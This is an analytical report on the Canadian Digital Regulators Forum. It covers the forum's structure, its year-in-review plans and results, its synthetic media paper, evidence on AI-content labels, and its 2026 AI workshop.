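# The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum: its yearly plans and reports on artificial intelligence

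## What is the forum, and how does it plan and report its work?

The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum is an informal partnership of four federal bodies whose work touches digital markets: the Competition Bureau, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) and the Copyright Board of Canada. The heads of the first three set it up in June 2023, and the Copyright Board joined in August 2024. The forum has no powers of its own. Its members use it to share information and study subjects that concern more than one of them, especially artificial intelligence (AI). They have also published two short year-in-review documents, which each review one year's work and preview the next, and are the closest thing the forum has to a public plan.

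### Four mandates and one advertisement

The forum's members are different kinds of bodies. On its page about the forum, the Competition Bureau describes itself as an independent law enforcement agency that protects and promotes competition. The CRTC and the Copyright Board are administrative tribunals. The CRTC regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and bases its decisions on the public record of its hearings. The Copyright Board sets tariffs for the use of copyrights that owners manage collectively, settles individual cases when the parties disagree, and licenses the use of works whose owners cannot be found. The OPC oversees two federal privacy laws, one for government institutions and one for the private sector, but it cannot issue orders. In the OPC's *Consolidated issue sheets for a general information session (ETHI)* (2025), briefing notes for a parliamentary committee, the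 Privacy Commissioner calls the office's investigative recommendations non-binding. If persuasion fails, the Commissioner can in some circumstances go to the Federal Court.

Suppose a company texts people a video in which a well-known singer appears to recommend an investment, but someone made it by cloning the singer's face and voice with AI and adding a real song. For the Bureau, this may be deceptive marketing under the Competition Act. For the OPC, the clone is a use of personal information that must comply with private-sector privacy law. The CRTC is involved because the video was sent as a commercial message, and it shares enforcement of Canada's anti-spam law with the Bureau and the OPC. The Copyright Board is the least directly involved and would not pursue the advertiser, but questions about who counts as the author of AI-generated material and who should be paid for it bear on its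 work. Much of this division follows the OPC's release *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum publishes paper on synthetic media* (2025), which sorts the issues raised by deepfakes and other artificially generated media by each member's mandate.

A new regulator may soon handle the privacy part of such a case. Bill C-36, which Parliament had not passed by early November 2026, would move private-sector privacy from the OPC to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, and that month's federal budget set aside $176.3 million over five years to build it, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* (2026). The OPC would keep overseeing government institutions, but most of the forum's subjects concern companies. The new commission could join the forum only if all existing members agreed to invite it.

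### Where the idea came from

The model for the Canadian forum is the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the British competition, data protection and communications regulators launched on July 1, 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority joined them in April 2021. In *Collaborative Oversight*, a 2025 essay comparing such forums, Dana Cramer traces the idea to the Netherlands in 2021, Ireland and Australia in 2022, and then Canada.

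In June 2022, Konrad von Finckenstein and Elizabeth Denham publicly called for a Canadian version in *Canada Needs Coherent Digital Regulation (II)*, a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank. Von Finckenstein had led both the CRTC and the Competition Bureau. Denham had been the UK's Information Commissioner and, before that, an assistant privacy commissioner in Canada. They wrote that Canadian regulators already had memoranda of understanding with each other or with many outside partners, but no place to work out a common approach. They asked for "some sort of official assembly or council" and suggested four members, including the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. The actual forum has the Copyright Board instead. No financial regulator has joined it, although the British and Dutch forums each have one.

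It is hard to tell whether the memo influenced anyone. The three founding heads established the forum on June 8, 2023, and the Competition Bureau's announcement the next day, *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum established to better serve Canadians* (2023), does not mention the memo or the UK. It names two subjects for joint work, AI and data portability (a customer's ability to move data from one service to another). The Copyright Board joined fourteen months later for more specific reasons. In the OPC's *Copyright Board of Canada joins Canadian Digital Regulators Forum* (2024), the members cited the Board's expertise in copyright as business models and technologies change, and Drew Olsen, the Board's chief executive, added that the Board was still defining its role as an economic regulator and could not do so alone.

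In its first year the forum also joined the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation (INDRC), which links the five national forums. Cramer says the network began in June 2023 and is led by the UK's DRCF. Patterson (2024), in *Digital regulators forums*, a commentary from the law firm Dentons, says the network aims to make digital regulation more coherent within and between countries. Cramer considers its clearest product to be a November 2024 workshop with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The network, like the Canadian forum, is a place for regulators to talk, and it has no authority over them.

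### From recommendation to workplan

The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum's *Terms of Reference*, a document of a few pages signed by all four member heads, sets out the forum's rules. Any member can propose an issue for joint work. A core working group of senior officials and employees from each member develops these proposals into recommendations and aims to meet every quarter. The member heads then meet once or twice a fiscal year to confirm the priorities and workplans.

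The role of chair rotates annually among the heads, who choose each chair unanimously. The chair sets strategic priorities and deadlines in consultation with the other members and needs their agreement for the forum's activities. The secretariat is a single employee of the chair's agency, so the administrative work moves with the chair. Matthew Boswell, then Commissioner of Competition, chaired Year One (June 2023 to spring 2024). Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne chaired Year Two, and Vicky Eatrides of the CRTC took over in spring 2025 for Year Three. The June 2026 version of the Bureau's page lists no later change of chair. Boswell no longer represents the Bureau at the forum. The CRTC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum hosting interactive workshop* (2026) names Jeanne Pratt, the interim commissioner, as the Bureau's representative.

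The few public details of the forum's practice fit this procedure. In an account by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Rebecca Ianno of the Competition Bureau described representatives of the three founding agencies developing two overarching priorities in the first year. According to the OPC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum marks successful first year* (2024), the agencies met in May 2024 to review the past year and set the next agenda, and the first year-in-review document came out on May 21. The second cycle was slower. The agency heads met in early spring 2025, but the release announcing the synthetic media paper and the second year-in-review document is dated September 18, about half a year later.

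Participation is voluntary, and the members do not intend any decision taken under the terms to bind them. The forum gives them no formal advice or direction, and each member stays accountable for its own mandate. A workplan is therefore a statement of shared intentions, and a member that neglected its part would not break any rule. The terms do not require the members to publish plans or reports. The members adopted that practice themselves and could end it without amending the terms. The terms also do not provide for outsiders to comment on drafts, but the chair may, if the members agree, invite stakeholders to observe a meeting or present at one.

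The terms do not say why the design is so loose, but there is a good reason for it. Two of the four members are tribunals, and a tribunal that had bound itself in a private meeting to a joint position on AI would have trouble giving a fair hearing to a company that disputed it. Patterson notes that each regulator must by law decide independently, yet the forum is meant to bring their work closer together, and leaves open whether they will influence each other's enforcement.

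### What the members may share

Under the terms of reference, members agree to share, where appropriate, information such as proposals, news of upcoming initiatives, non-confidential submissions to their consultations, and important research or market analysis. They may also lend each other staff and open their training to one another. The provision for enforcement information is weaker. Members "may" share it, within their existing authorities, where it relates to their shared regulatory mandate. This gives them no new legal power to disclose, so any file that a statute kept confidential before June 2023 is still confidential.

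Enforcement of Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL) is outside this arrangement. It continues under the OPC's *CASL memorandum of understanding* (2014), which the Bureau, the CRTC and the OPC signed in the autumn of 2013, almost ten years before the forum existed. The terms of reference give no reason for the exception, but the law may explain it. As Patterson explains, section 57 requires these three regulators to consult one another, section 58 lets them share information with each other, and section 59 limits the use of that information to purposes connected with the law. Section 56, in the Department of Justice Canada's text, lets private organizations report suspected violations to the same three. The law does not mention the Copyright Board, the forum's fourth member, and moving anti-spam work into the forum would have put case information within the Board's reach.

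The memorandum is also far more detailed than the terms of reference. Each regulator notifies the others when its enforcement may affect their interests, ordinarily as soon as the need becomes evident. Officials meet at least quarterly. A regulator that receives information solely from another must protect it as far as the law allows, and needs written consent before using it for anything other than anti-spam enforcement. Once the Commissioner of Competition tells the others of a decision to pursue a matter under the criminal provisions, all cooperation and information sharing on that matter stop.

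### The public record

The workplans that the member heads confirm do not appear to have been published. As of June 2026, the Bureau's list of forum publications has twelve entries: five news releases, the terms of reference, a joint statement with the INDRC and the OECD, the two year-in-review documents, and three texts on substantive subjects (synthetic media, digital design and principles for AI). The OPC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*, as of August 2026, lists most of the same items by year. Neither list includes a separate workplan, so outsiders have only the "preview" half of each year-in-review document to learn what the forum intends to do. The lists also don't include a review of Year Three, which should have ended in the spring of 2026 if it followed the earlier pattern.

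The OPC's annual report for 2024–25, on the Government of Canada's publications site, also has a section on the forum, and the briefing notes of October 2025 include a page on Year Two. The Copyright Board of Canada lists the synthetic media paper among its own reports in *Other Reports and Publications*.

The UK forum has been more open about its plans than Canada's. In a 2022 memo, Von Finckenstein and Denham wrote that the heads of its four agencies met every quarter to set a collective workplan, and they listed its subjects, including design frameworks, algorithmic processing, end-to-end encryption and children's safety online. When Cramer surveyed the five forums in early 2025, the UK forum had its own website with terms of reference, policy papers and research, and Cramer judged it the most transparent of them. Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum also had a full website, with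 publications, news releases and a way for the public to contact it. Cramer marked Canada's forum "Yes/No" for public reporting.

### Cramer's two complaints

That "Yes/No" is based on Cramer's first criticism, that the Canadian forum scattered its material over various government pages. The CRTC, to its credit, hosts the essay on its own website. The criticism is somewhat weaker now, because the Bureau's page and the OPC's each list the main publications. But the forum still publishes through its members' sites, and Cramer wanted a dedicated website so that people could see what regulators were planning in time to object. For that they would need the workplan early in the year, and the lists only give them finished papers.

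The second criticism is about the forum's legal basis. Cramer argues that forums of this kind need a memorandum of understanding to operate, but that Canada's forum cites only the anti-spam memorandum, to which the Copyright Board is not a party. In Cramer's view, terms of reference do not give the forum the "teeth" for coordinated regulation of online platforms.

This puts too much weight on the type of document. The anti-spam memorandum is also "not intended to be legally binding", any signatory can leave on thirty days' notice, and no signatory has to share information against its own interests under the laws it enforces. The memorandum's force comes from the statute behind it, and no such statute covers the forum's wider subjects. The Competition Bureau lists the forum's terms of reference in the same table of cooperation documents as its memorandum with Health Canada. The UK forum also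 had no statutory basis when von Finckenstein and Denham held it up as a model, but it had staff on secondment from each agency and its own chief executive, while the Canadian terms provide for a one-person secretariat that changes hands every year.

Cramer's point does hold for procedure. The forum's terms have no rules like the anti-spam memorandum's on when to notify, how to protect the information a partner shares and how it may be used. In the case of the cloned singer, the Bureau, the CRTC and the OPC could follow those rules for the text message. For any part of the case outside the anti-spam law, and for anything they raised with the Copyright Board, they would have only the general permission to share "where appropriate". A memorandum among all four could fill that gap while keeping the forum voluntary, but it could not authorize disclosures that their statutes forbid.

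## What did the forum promise each year, and what did it report?

The forum published its first year-in-review document, *Year one in review and year two preview*, in May 2024 and its second, *Year Two in review and Year Three preview*, in September 2025. Readers can compare the plans in the second half of each document with what the forum did next. A news release issued with each document gives its highlights. At a 2024 privacy conference in Toronto, staff of the three founding members described the first year's work and the plans for the second year.

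### Year One: learning about AI and each other

The forum published no plan in advance for its first year. The Competition Bureau's launch announcement said only that the three agencies would exchange best practices, conduct research and collaborate on matters "such as" AI and data portability. Staff and the forum described the year's two priorities, closer relations among the members and a shared understanding of AI, only after the year had ended, so an outsider can't tell whether the members changed their goals during it.

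The first priority largely repeated the forum's terms of reference, in which members agree to develop a shared understanding of each other's roles, responsibilities and governing legislation. According to Patterson's summary of the first year-in-review document, they spent the year doing this and looking for possible synergies. Eatrides said in the OPC's May 2024 release that the agencies had gained "a deeper understanding of each other's work". That may well be true, but it is the opinion of a member agency's head about the forum's own progress, and the release gives no evidence for it.

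The AI priority was more specific. According to the IAPP, Grace Angkasa, a senior analyst at the CRTC, told the Toronto conference that the members had set three objectives. They wanted to establish a common definition of AI, raise awareness of how it could complicate their regulatory work, and brainstorm "underlying principles and considerations for regulating AI".

The agencies used a speaker series. The OPC's release says it had eight parts and brought in internationally recognized academics and industry experts to speak to employees of all three agencies. The IAPP's account says the speakers were outside academics and the agencies' own experts. Both descriptions could be accurate, but neither names a speaker or a topic. It would be most useful to know who the industry speakers were, because Angkasa also said that much AI governance starts as voluntary measures from industry and that major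 companies are pushing for such standards.

Talks are a sensible way to raise awareness, the second of the three aims, but it is harder to say how far they got. Angkasa thought that limited computing power and a shortage of good training data were still holding back many AI technologies, and that it was "still a bit unclear" how much generative AI would affect the members' sectors, or how. This was a reasonable view in mid-2024, but it also means that after eight sessions the staff had not settled how AI would affect each mandate, which was the purpose of the priority.

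It is unclear whether the members ever agreed on a definition of AI. The May 2024 release does not list one among the year's accomplishments, Patterson mentions none, and no title on the OPC's list of forum publications, as of August 2026, suggests one. They may have settled on a working definition in private. The closest public equivalent is narrower and appears in the OPC's September 2025 release, which describes synthetic media as artificially generated images, video, text or audio, including deepfakes. A common definition of AI would have had no legal force, because each member applies its own statutes, but it would have helped officials exchange information, since one agency might count a simple pricing program as AI and another might not.

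The other Year One results were international. The members took part in a 2023 series of online sessions that Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), an intergovernmental economic group, ran on digital markets. Patterson identifies one Canadian contribution, from an official in the Bureau's new Digital Enforcement Directorate, on how consumer protection and competition enforcement interact in matters involving AI and "dark patterns" (deceptive design). The forum also joined the INDRC, the network of national forums. Dufresne later called joining one of the forum's "first orders of business" in a joint statement by the network and the OECD, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2024) published in November 2024.

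All of these results are activities that the members hosted, attended or joined. This fits fairly well with the first year's stated purpose, which was learning. The priorities included little that the public could see.

### Year Two: a recommendation or a paper?

The plan for Year Two sounded more ambitious. David Stenton, a policy analyst at the OPC, told the Toronto conference that the top priority was to choose one subtopic of AI and, in the IAPP's words, "issue a joint-policy recommendation" that touched on each agency's jurisdiction. The members had not yet chosen the subtopic. They also planned to identify other policy issues that cut across their mandates, and Stenton said this second stream of work "could take the form of a mapping exercise" showing trends and what each agency was doing.

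The subtopic was synthetic media. The forum published its paper, *Synthetic media in the digital landscape*, on September 18, 2025, and the OPC called it a major milestone in a release that day. The paper reviews regulation around the world and considers the benefits and drawbacks of synthetic media in light of each member's mandate.

The paper meets part of the aim that the IAPP reported, because it covers a single AI subtopic in which all the members have a stake. But according to the release, it gives an overview with "key considerations for individuals and organizations" and then sets out each member's concerns separately. Digital Policy Alert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum released paper on synthetic media in digital landscape* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, summarizes the paper in much the same way and stresses the legal uncertainties in Canada and abroad.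 Neither summary mentions a joint recommendation from the four members. The closest is a set of three considerations for designing labels on synthetic content, which the release attributes to the Bureau alone.

However, the forum may never have promised as much as the conference report implies. "Joint-policy recommendation" is the reporter's paraphrase. In the milder words that the IAPP quotes directly, Stenton described "an eagerness to delve into a particular (AI) topic" from various regulatory and policy perspectives. A paper with four separate perspectives fits that description well. The paper is not a joint recommendation, but this evidence doesn't show that the forum broke a promise.

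The forum's members could have jointly proposed a rule to the government, such as a common labelling rule for deepfakes. In the terms of reference, they agree to work together, where appropriate, "as legislative changes arise in relation to the digital economy". The CRTC and the Copyright Board, as tribunals, might have hesitated to endorse a rule in public. Having each regulator write about its own mandate avoids this problem, but it leaves open what the regulators would do when their interests conflict. For example, the Competition Bureau might want a label that consumers notice at once, while the CRTC might worry about its effect on Canadian producers who use AI to cut costs.

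The mapping exercise does not appear among the Year Two highlights in the September 2025 release, or on the publication lists of the OPC and the Competition Bureau. Stenton had presented it only as a possibility. The second stream of work may have continued in a smaller form, though. During Year Two, Dufresne spoke at an INDRC and OECD event on synthetic media and deceptive design, and a 2026 article covered deceptive design again. The members thus found at least one more issue that crossed their mandates.

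The other Year Two results in the OPC's release are talks. Members spoke at the IAPP's Canadian Privacy Symposium and at the Bureau's 2024 Competition Summit, which was about AI and drew more than 500 participants, according to the Competition Bureau (2024) in *Competition Bureau publishes report on Canada's Competition Summit 2024*. All four member heads took part in a roundtable there. Patterson reports that Boswell said their work "intersects more than ever", and that each head then described a separate piece of business:

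- Dufresne mentioned an investigation into consent for the use of personal information in AI.
- Olsen expected the Copyright Board to face questions about how to value content created using AI.
- Eatrides expected AI-generated material to come up in the CRTC's consultations on what counts as Canadian content.
- Boswell pointed to the Bureau's own consultation on AI and competition.

The synthetic media paper followed the same pattern a year later, with one subject and four accounts of it.

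The INDRC event was almost certainly the workshop with the OECD on November 8, 2024. Cramer writes that it had four sessions on how digital regulatory frameworks interact, with panelists from government, universities, law offices and some companies. An agenda is online, but there is no public recording. The forum can fairly count Dufresne's remarks as an output, but the release does not report any outcome, meaning an effect on how Canadian or foreign regulators act. When the Copyright Board joined in August 2024, Boswell said in the OPC's announcement that the collaboration would help build the capacity for "quick, efficient, and evidence-based action", but none of the reported Year Two results is such an action.

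### The late report

The review of Year Two, the preview of Year Three and the synthetic media paper all came out about half a year after the member heads met to discuss Year Two and plan Year Three. In the first cycle, the wait was less than a month.

The delay makes it harder to separate one year's work from the next. The forum presented the synthetic media paper as the end of Year Two, but published it several months into Year Three, under a different chair. The delay also made the preview of Year Three much less useful, because nearly half of that year had passed before outsiders could read it.

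The OPC did not explain the delay in its release. Cramer argues that adding a member can delay a forum's work because the existing members have to bring the new one on board. The Copyright Board joined partway through Year Two, and the paper needed a part on copyright. This could explain some of the delay, but the heads had already met by early spring and could have published the review and preview without waiting for the paper.

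### Year Three: a workshop and some articles

The plans for Year Three were easier to check. According to the OPC's September 2025 release, the priorities included hosting a workshop for stakeholders and publishing a series of articles on developments in digital markets. An outsider can see whether a workshop was held or an article was published, but not whether regulators have reached a "shared understanding". The release does not tie either promise to AI.

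The workshop returned to the subject of AI. On May 11, 2026, the CRTC announced that it would be held online on May 21, and that videos and a report would be made public afterwards. Eatrides had become chair about a year earlier, so the workshop fell at the very end of Year Three or just after it. In August 2026 the OPC's list included the announcement but no report.

Two texts from 2026 are the likely candidates for the series of articles, although neither list labels them that way. One is *Digital Design to Support Informed Consumer Choices*. *Designing for Privacy*, a conference slide deck, describes it as an article by the OPC and the Bureau, so it seems to be the work of two members even though it appears among the forum's publications. The members need not all take part in everything, but this article should not count as a position of all four.

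The other text is *Canadian Regulatory Perspectives on Principles Informing the Development and Use of AI*. Both lists seem to run from newest to oldest, so it probably appeared after the workshop announcement, and the Competition Bureau's list included it by June 2026. Its subject is close to the third AI aim that Angkasa described in 2024, which concerned underlying principles. If the text grew out of that aim, the forum took about three years from its launch to publish something on it. The series is short, with only two articles, but the forum broadly did what it had promised for Year Three.

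In August 2026 the OPC's list still had no review of the year and no preview of Year Four. The members may have been late again, since a review on the previous year's timetable would have come out in mid-September. But if Year Four began in the spring, it had already run for months without a public plan.

### Data portability, algorithms and platform data

The launch announcement of June 2023 mentioned data portability alongside AI, but the topic does not appear in the Year One accomplishments in the OPC's release, the Year Two plans that staff described, the Year Three priorities or any title on the publication lists. None of the releases explains why. The Competition Bureau had named it only as an example of a common interest, so the members did not go back on a commitment. It would still have been a good subject for them, because letting customers take their data with them makes it easier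 to leave a dominant service, which matters to the Bureau, but also sends personal information from one company to another, which is a concern for the OPC.

Neither the terms of reference nor the forum's releases name algorithms or platform data as priorities. The section of the terms headed "Information and Data Sharing" is about members sharing what they know from their own work, and it does not commit them to study the data that platforms collect.

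The Competition Bureau's separate projects can be mistaken for the forum's work. The Bureau's *Public and stakeholder consultations* lists discussion papers on algorithmic pricing (June 2025), AI and competition (March 2024) and big data (2018, before the forum existed). Patterson notes that the 2024 paper prominently mentions collaboration with the OPC and the CRTC on emerging technologies. But in its news about the summit, the Bureau lists the forum and the consultation on that paper as two separate parts of its work on AI. The papers show what one member was interested in, but they are not the forum's work or evidence of a joint plan.

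Cramer thinks that digital regulators' forums in general are wrong to focus on AI. Drawing on the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, Cramer argues that AI consists of many components that existing regulators can deal with under existing rules, so the forums should concentrate on the business models of the platform companies. One possible exception is that the forums could jointly map which of those companies are developing AI.

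This criticism applies only partly to the Canadian forum. In the synthetic media paper, each member applied its existing mandate to a particular use of AI, which is close to what Cramer recommends. The criticism applies more to the forum's dropping of data portability, a subject that bears directly on how platforms keep their customers. The forum has not published a map of the kind Cramer suggests, if it has made one.

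### Promises and results by year

| Year | Chair | Priority | Reported result | What cannot be confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year One (June 2023 to spring 2024) | Matthew Boswell, Competition Bureau | Closer relations among members; a shared understanding of AI | Eight-part speaker series; APEC sessions; entry into the INDRC | Whether the members agreed on a definition of AI |
| Year Two (spring 2024 to spring 2025) | Philippe Dufresne, OPC | One AI subtopic for a joint policy recommendation, as the IAPP put it; other cross-cutting issues, possibly with a mapping | Synthetic media paper (September 2025); talks; remarks at an INDRC and OECD event | Whether the members ever attempted a joint recommendation or a mapping |
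| Year Three (from spring 2025) | Vicky Eatrides, CRTC | A stakeholder workshop; a series of articles on digital markets | No review by August 2026; the members' lists show a workshop announcement and two texts | Whether the two texts are the promised series; whether the workshop report came out after August 2026 |

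## What do the forum's papers and workshop say about AI?

*Synthetic media in the digital landscape*, the paper that closed Year Two, is the forum's best-documented work on AI. In it, each member considers synthetic media under its own mandate. Two shorter texts and a workshop followed in 2026.

### Four views of synthetic media

The CRTC is the most hopeful of the four. In the summary released with the paper by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the CRTC describes synthetic media as new tools that could help Canadian creators cut costs and increase accessibility. It adds that creators need to be open about using them if the creative industries are to keep their support. That openness matters to the CRTC because it decides what counts as Canadian content. Singh (2026) reports in *Federal regulators to examine AI impacts on competition, privacy and broadcasting* that unions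 for actors and writers have urged the CRTC not to give AI-generated material that status. The CRTC could hardly apply such a rule without knowing how producers had made a program.

The Competition Bureau is concerned with deception. Using a deepfake to mislead the public may violate the deceptive marketing provisions of the Competition Act and the anti-spam law, so the Bureau would not need a special AI law to act against the advertisement with the cloned singer. The Bureau notes that consumers find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from other content, and it discusses labels as a possible remedy. The release mentions that the Bureau offers three considerations for designing labels, but does not list them.

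The Copyright Board writes about authorship and fair pay, two closely connected issues. The Board sets tariffs for works that have owners. If the law recognizes no author for a song that a machine composed, it is unclear who would collect the tariff. The Board does not make the law on authorship. Its paper reviews how governments and regulators in Canada and abroad have responded to these issues. Patterson recounts that at the Competition Summit a year earlier, Olsen pointed to the federal industry department's consultation on copyright and generative AI.

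Deepfakes often use personal information to copy a person accurately, and the OPC affirms that any such use must comply with federal private-sector privacy law. The OPC also examines whether the finished image or recording may itself be personal information, though the release does not include its answer. If the singer's video did count as personal information, privacy law could apply to a company that stored or shared it, as well as to whoever made it.

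The members' concerns overlap most on disclosure. The CRTC wants openness about how creators use AI, and the Bureau wants consumers to recognize synthetic content. They differ more on money. The CRTC welcomes savings that may come partly from replacing the work of actors, writers or musicians, while the Board is asking how creators can be paid fairly. One mandate also can't replace another. A licence for the song in the singer's video would settle the copyright question but not the privacy and deception problems.

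According to Digital Policy Alert, the paper also covers the European Union's AI Act, initiatives in the United States and the UK, and two Canadian measures: a voluntary code for companies that develop generative AI and an AI strategy for the federal public service. Neither Canadian measure imposes a legal duty on a private company. The summaries mention no joint recommendation, though this gap would have been an obvious subject for one.

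The members had already said that they should work together. The Wire Report's *Coordinated effort is ‘essential’ in tackling AI policy issues* (2024) took its headline from the summit roundtable, where Boswell said that "many of the concerns around AI cut across our mandates". The paper supports this but only describes the overlap.

### Do labels work?

The best Canadian evidence on labels is *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025), a study for the Dais, a Toronto think tank, published six months before the forum's paper. The researchers tested labels on 2,472 residents of Canada aged 16 and over between September and November 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first 50 posts from their Facebook feeds. The researchers added two AI-generated posts, one about the House of Commons, and asked participants to scroll as they normally would.

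The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw the posts without a label, another saw a small disclaimer at the top of each post, and the third saw a full-screen warning that hid each post until they removed it. All participants then answered questions about what they had seen.

| | No label | Small label | Full-screen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled seeing the House of Commons post | 46% | Closer to no label | 39% |
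| Recalled seeing the other post | 67% | Closer to no label | 43% |
| Called the labelling effective | 39% | 39% | 60% |
| Called the labelling ineffective | 37% | 39% | 21% |

The small label did not significantly change anything the researchers measured. The full-screen label reduced the number of people who saw the posts, but those who did see them were as likely as anyone else to believe them and to say they would share them. When the study came out, no major platform used the full-screen label. TikTok, YouTube and Meta used small labels, and X and Bluesky had none.

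These results are evidence against small labels, but the experiment has limits. It covered only Facebook users on desktop computers with the Chrome browser, and many of them scrolled too quickly to remember the posts. The finding on belief is weaker than the finding on visibility, because people in the full-screen group who saw a post had chosen to open it and may have differed from the other groups. Oddly, 39 percent of people who had seen no label called the labelling effective, so the 21-point gap between them and the full-screen group is more informative than either figure alone.

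Other studies that Lockhart and Tessono review are more encouraging. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Gruzd, Mai and Soares found that a footnote and a blurred screen both reduced engagement with false posts about the war in Ukraine, with no significant difference between them. Those labels warned of misinformation, whereas the Dais labels identified posts as made by AI. This difference in wording may matter a good deal. Epstein and colleagues tested nine terms in five countries and found that people took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that content was misleading, but took "AI-generated" to describe where it came from, without being prompted to ask if it was true.

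This is awkward for the forum because its members need labels for different purposes. The CRTC wants producers to disclose their use of AI, and those who do would not want a label that suggests fraud. The Bureau needs consumers to notice fraud, and a neutral "AI-generated" label may not alert them to it. A single standard label would probably work badly for one of the two regulators.

Labels also wouldn't do much about the cloned singer. Many platforms rely on users to declare synthetic content, and a scammer has every reason not to. The Bureau's existing power to act against deceptive marketing matters more in that case than any label.

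Still, 82 percent of Canadian residents in an earlier Dais survey said platforms should label synthetic media and deepfakes. The federal government has since asked for views on regulating deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (July 2026). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, which appears to be the same consultation, covers the detection and identification of AI-generated content. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency*, a submission on the national AI strategy, favours a risk-based approach over labelling every use of AI. The Dais results are compatible with that view, since a full-screen warning is too intrusive for every retouched photograph but might suit a fake endorsement.

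### The UK forum's earlier paper

The UK forum, the DRCF, covered the same subject ten months before Canada's. *The Future of Synthetic Media* (2024) drew on desk research and discussions with other regulators, government, industry, academics and civil society. The DRCF also held workshops with experts from each of its members and wrote scenarios of possible futures. The Canadian release describes a review of regulation followed by the members' views, and does not mention any interviews, workshops or scenarios used to prepare the paper.

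Neither paper commits its regulators to much. The DRCF states that its paper summarizes stakeholders' views and is not a policy position. Stakeholders disagreed, for example, about whether a deepfake has to show a real person or could also be an invented scene from a war zone. The paper presents its forecasts for the next three to five years as opinions, and they are now two years old.

The more useful difference is in how the two papers are organized. The UK forum introduces its members separately, then arranges the material by use and by risk, which shows where more than one member's law applies. Its section on personalized content explains that a business breaking data protection principles may also be committing an unfair commercial practice under consumer law. A platform that hides its commercial use of people's data could therefore have to answer to two regulators. The Canadian summary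 has no equivalent explanation, although the same question arises between the OPC and the Bureau.

The UK paper is an imperfect model for Canada because the two forums have different members. The UK forum includes the financial regulator, which has an interest in fake investment promotions and disinformation that moves markets. Canada's forum could draw on the Copyright Board's expertise in authorship and pay, but the UK forum has no counterpart to the Board.

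### Principles and digital design in 2026

The cautious title of *Canadian Regulatory Perspectives on Principles Informing the Development and Use of AI* suggests that the paper is commentary rather than a new code. The title also resembles the theme of the May workshop, "regulatory perspectives on artificial intelligence", so the forum may have prepared the text for that event or drawn it from the discussion. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the Competition Bureau both list the paper without summarizing its principles. Both list a news release with the synthetic media paper, but not with this one.

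The members' own work shows more clearly how they apply their laws to AI. Singh reports that the federal privacy commissioner and provincial privacy authorities jointly found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws by collecting too much personal information, using data without consent and handling requests for access poorly. The finding may well come from the investigation into consent that Dufresne mentioned at the 2024 roundtable. The Bureau's concerns include market dominance, algorithmic pricing and collusion, and the use of deepfakes in marketing.

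Soon after the forum's launch, Commissioner Dufresne also recommended, in testimony on openparliament.ca, requiring privacy impact assessments for high-impact AI systems and letting people ask for an explanation of an AI decision about them. Someone who found a strange video of themselves, for example, could then ask how it came about. These are the OPC's proposals, and nothing in the forum's releases suggests that the other members have adopted them.

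The other text, *Digital Design to Support Informed Consumer Choices*, is part of a line of work that does not depend on AI. The conference slides in *Designing for Privacy* group the article with two international reports and a Canadian resolution on deceptive design, all from 2024. In a report on deceptive design patterns, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2024) described a check of websites and apps that it carried out with 25 other privacy authorities. The authorities worked for the first time with an international network of consumer protection agencies, because deceptive design affects both privacy and consumer protection.

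The check covered more than 1,000 websites and apps. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Canadian privacy regulators pass resolution to address privacy related harms*, 99 percent of the Canadian platforms examined had at least one deceptive feature. A platform needed only one such feature to be counted, so the figure shows that the practice is common but doesn't measure how much harm it does. Deceptive features were especially common on platforms for children. In the resolution, the privacy regulators urged organizations to avoid such designs and to build privacy and young people's best interests into their products.

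Deceptive design is a good subject for the OPC and the Bureau to share because an app that makes it hard to refuse tracking may collect personal information without real consent and also mislead the user as a consumer. Neither the article's title nor its description on the slide mentions AI, and an app can make tracking hard to refuse without using AI.

### The May 2026 workshop

The forum held a three-and-a-half-hour online workshop on AI on May 21, 2026. The CRTC invited stakeholders who wanted "to actively contribute". They were to discuss how AI affects their fields, how they expect it to develop over the next five years, and where they might collaborate.

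The heads of all four member agencies were due to appear on a panel at the workshop. Lexpert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum workshop will feature regulatory perspectives on AI* names two presenters, Scott Hutton, a CRTC vice-president, and Claire Woodside, acting director at Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre. The program resembled the UK forum's 2024 method in that it involved stakeholders and foresight specialists and looked five years ahead. The Canadian forum was adding this step after publishing its main paper on AI, though it could still use the results in later work.

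Lexpert wrote that people who had not registered could watch the promised recordings, but in August 2026 the OPC's list still did not include the recordings or the workshop report. Lexpert and Singh published their coverage before the event, so it describes only the plans. Until the forum releases the recordings or the report, people who did not attend have no official account of what participants said or whether they changed any regulator's mind.

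### Should the forum study AI at all?

Cramer would prefer the forum to work on a coordinated strategy toward the online platforms its members already regulate. Cramer borrows Mueller's argument that existing rules already cover the components of AI, and also worries that studying AI as a subject leaves regulators less time for that strategy. Cramer would have them "focus on companies as the root of emerging technologies".

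The forum has a fair answer to Mueller's argument, because its members apply their existing rules in the synthetic media paper. The OPC's OpenAI case also depended on ordinary questions about collecting data, getting consent and giving people access to their information.

This does not answer the point about capacity. When Cramer did the research in early 2025, none of the five national forums had produced any joint regulation, and the Canadian forum's later publications include none. If each member only applies its own mandate, it could write its part of a paper alone. A forum's benefit has to come from where those mandates overlap, and the Canadian release says little about that.

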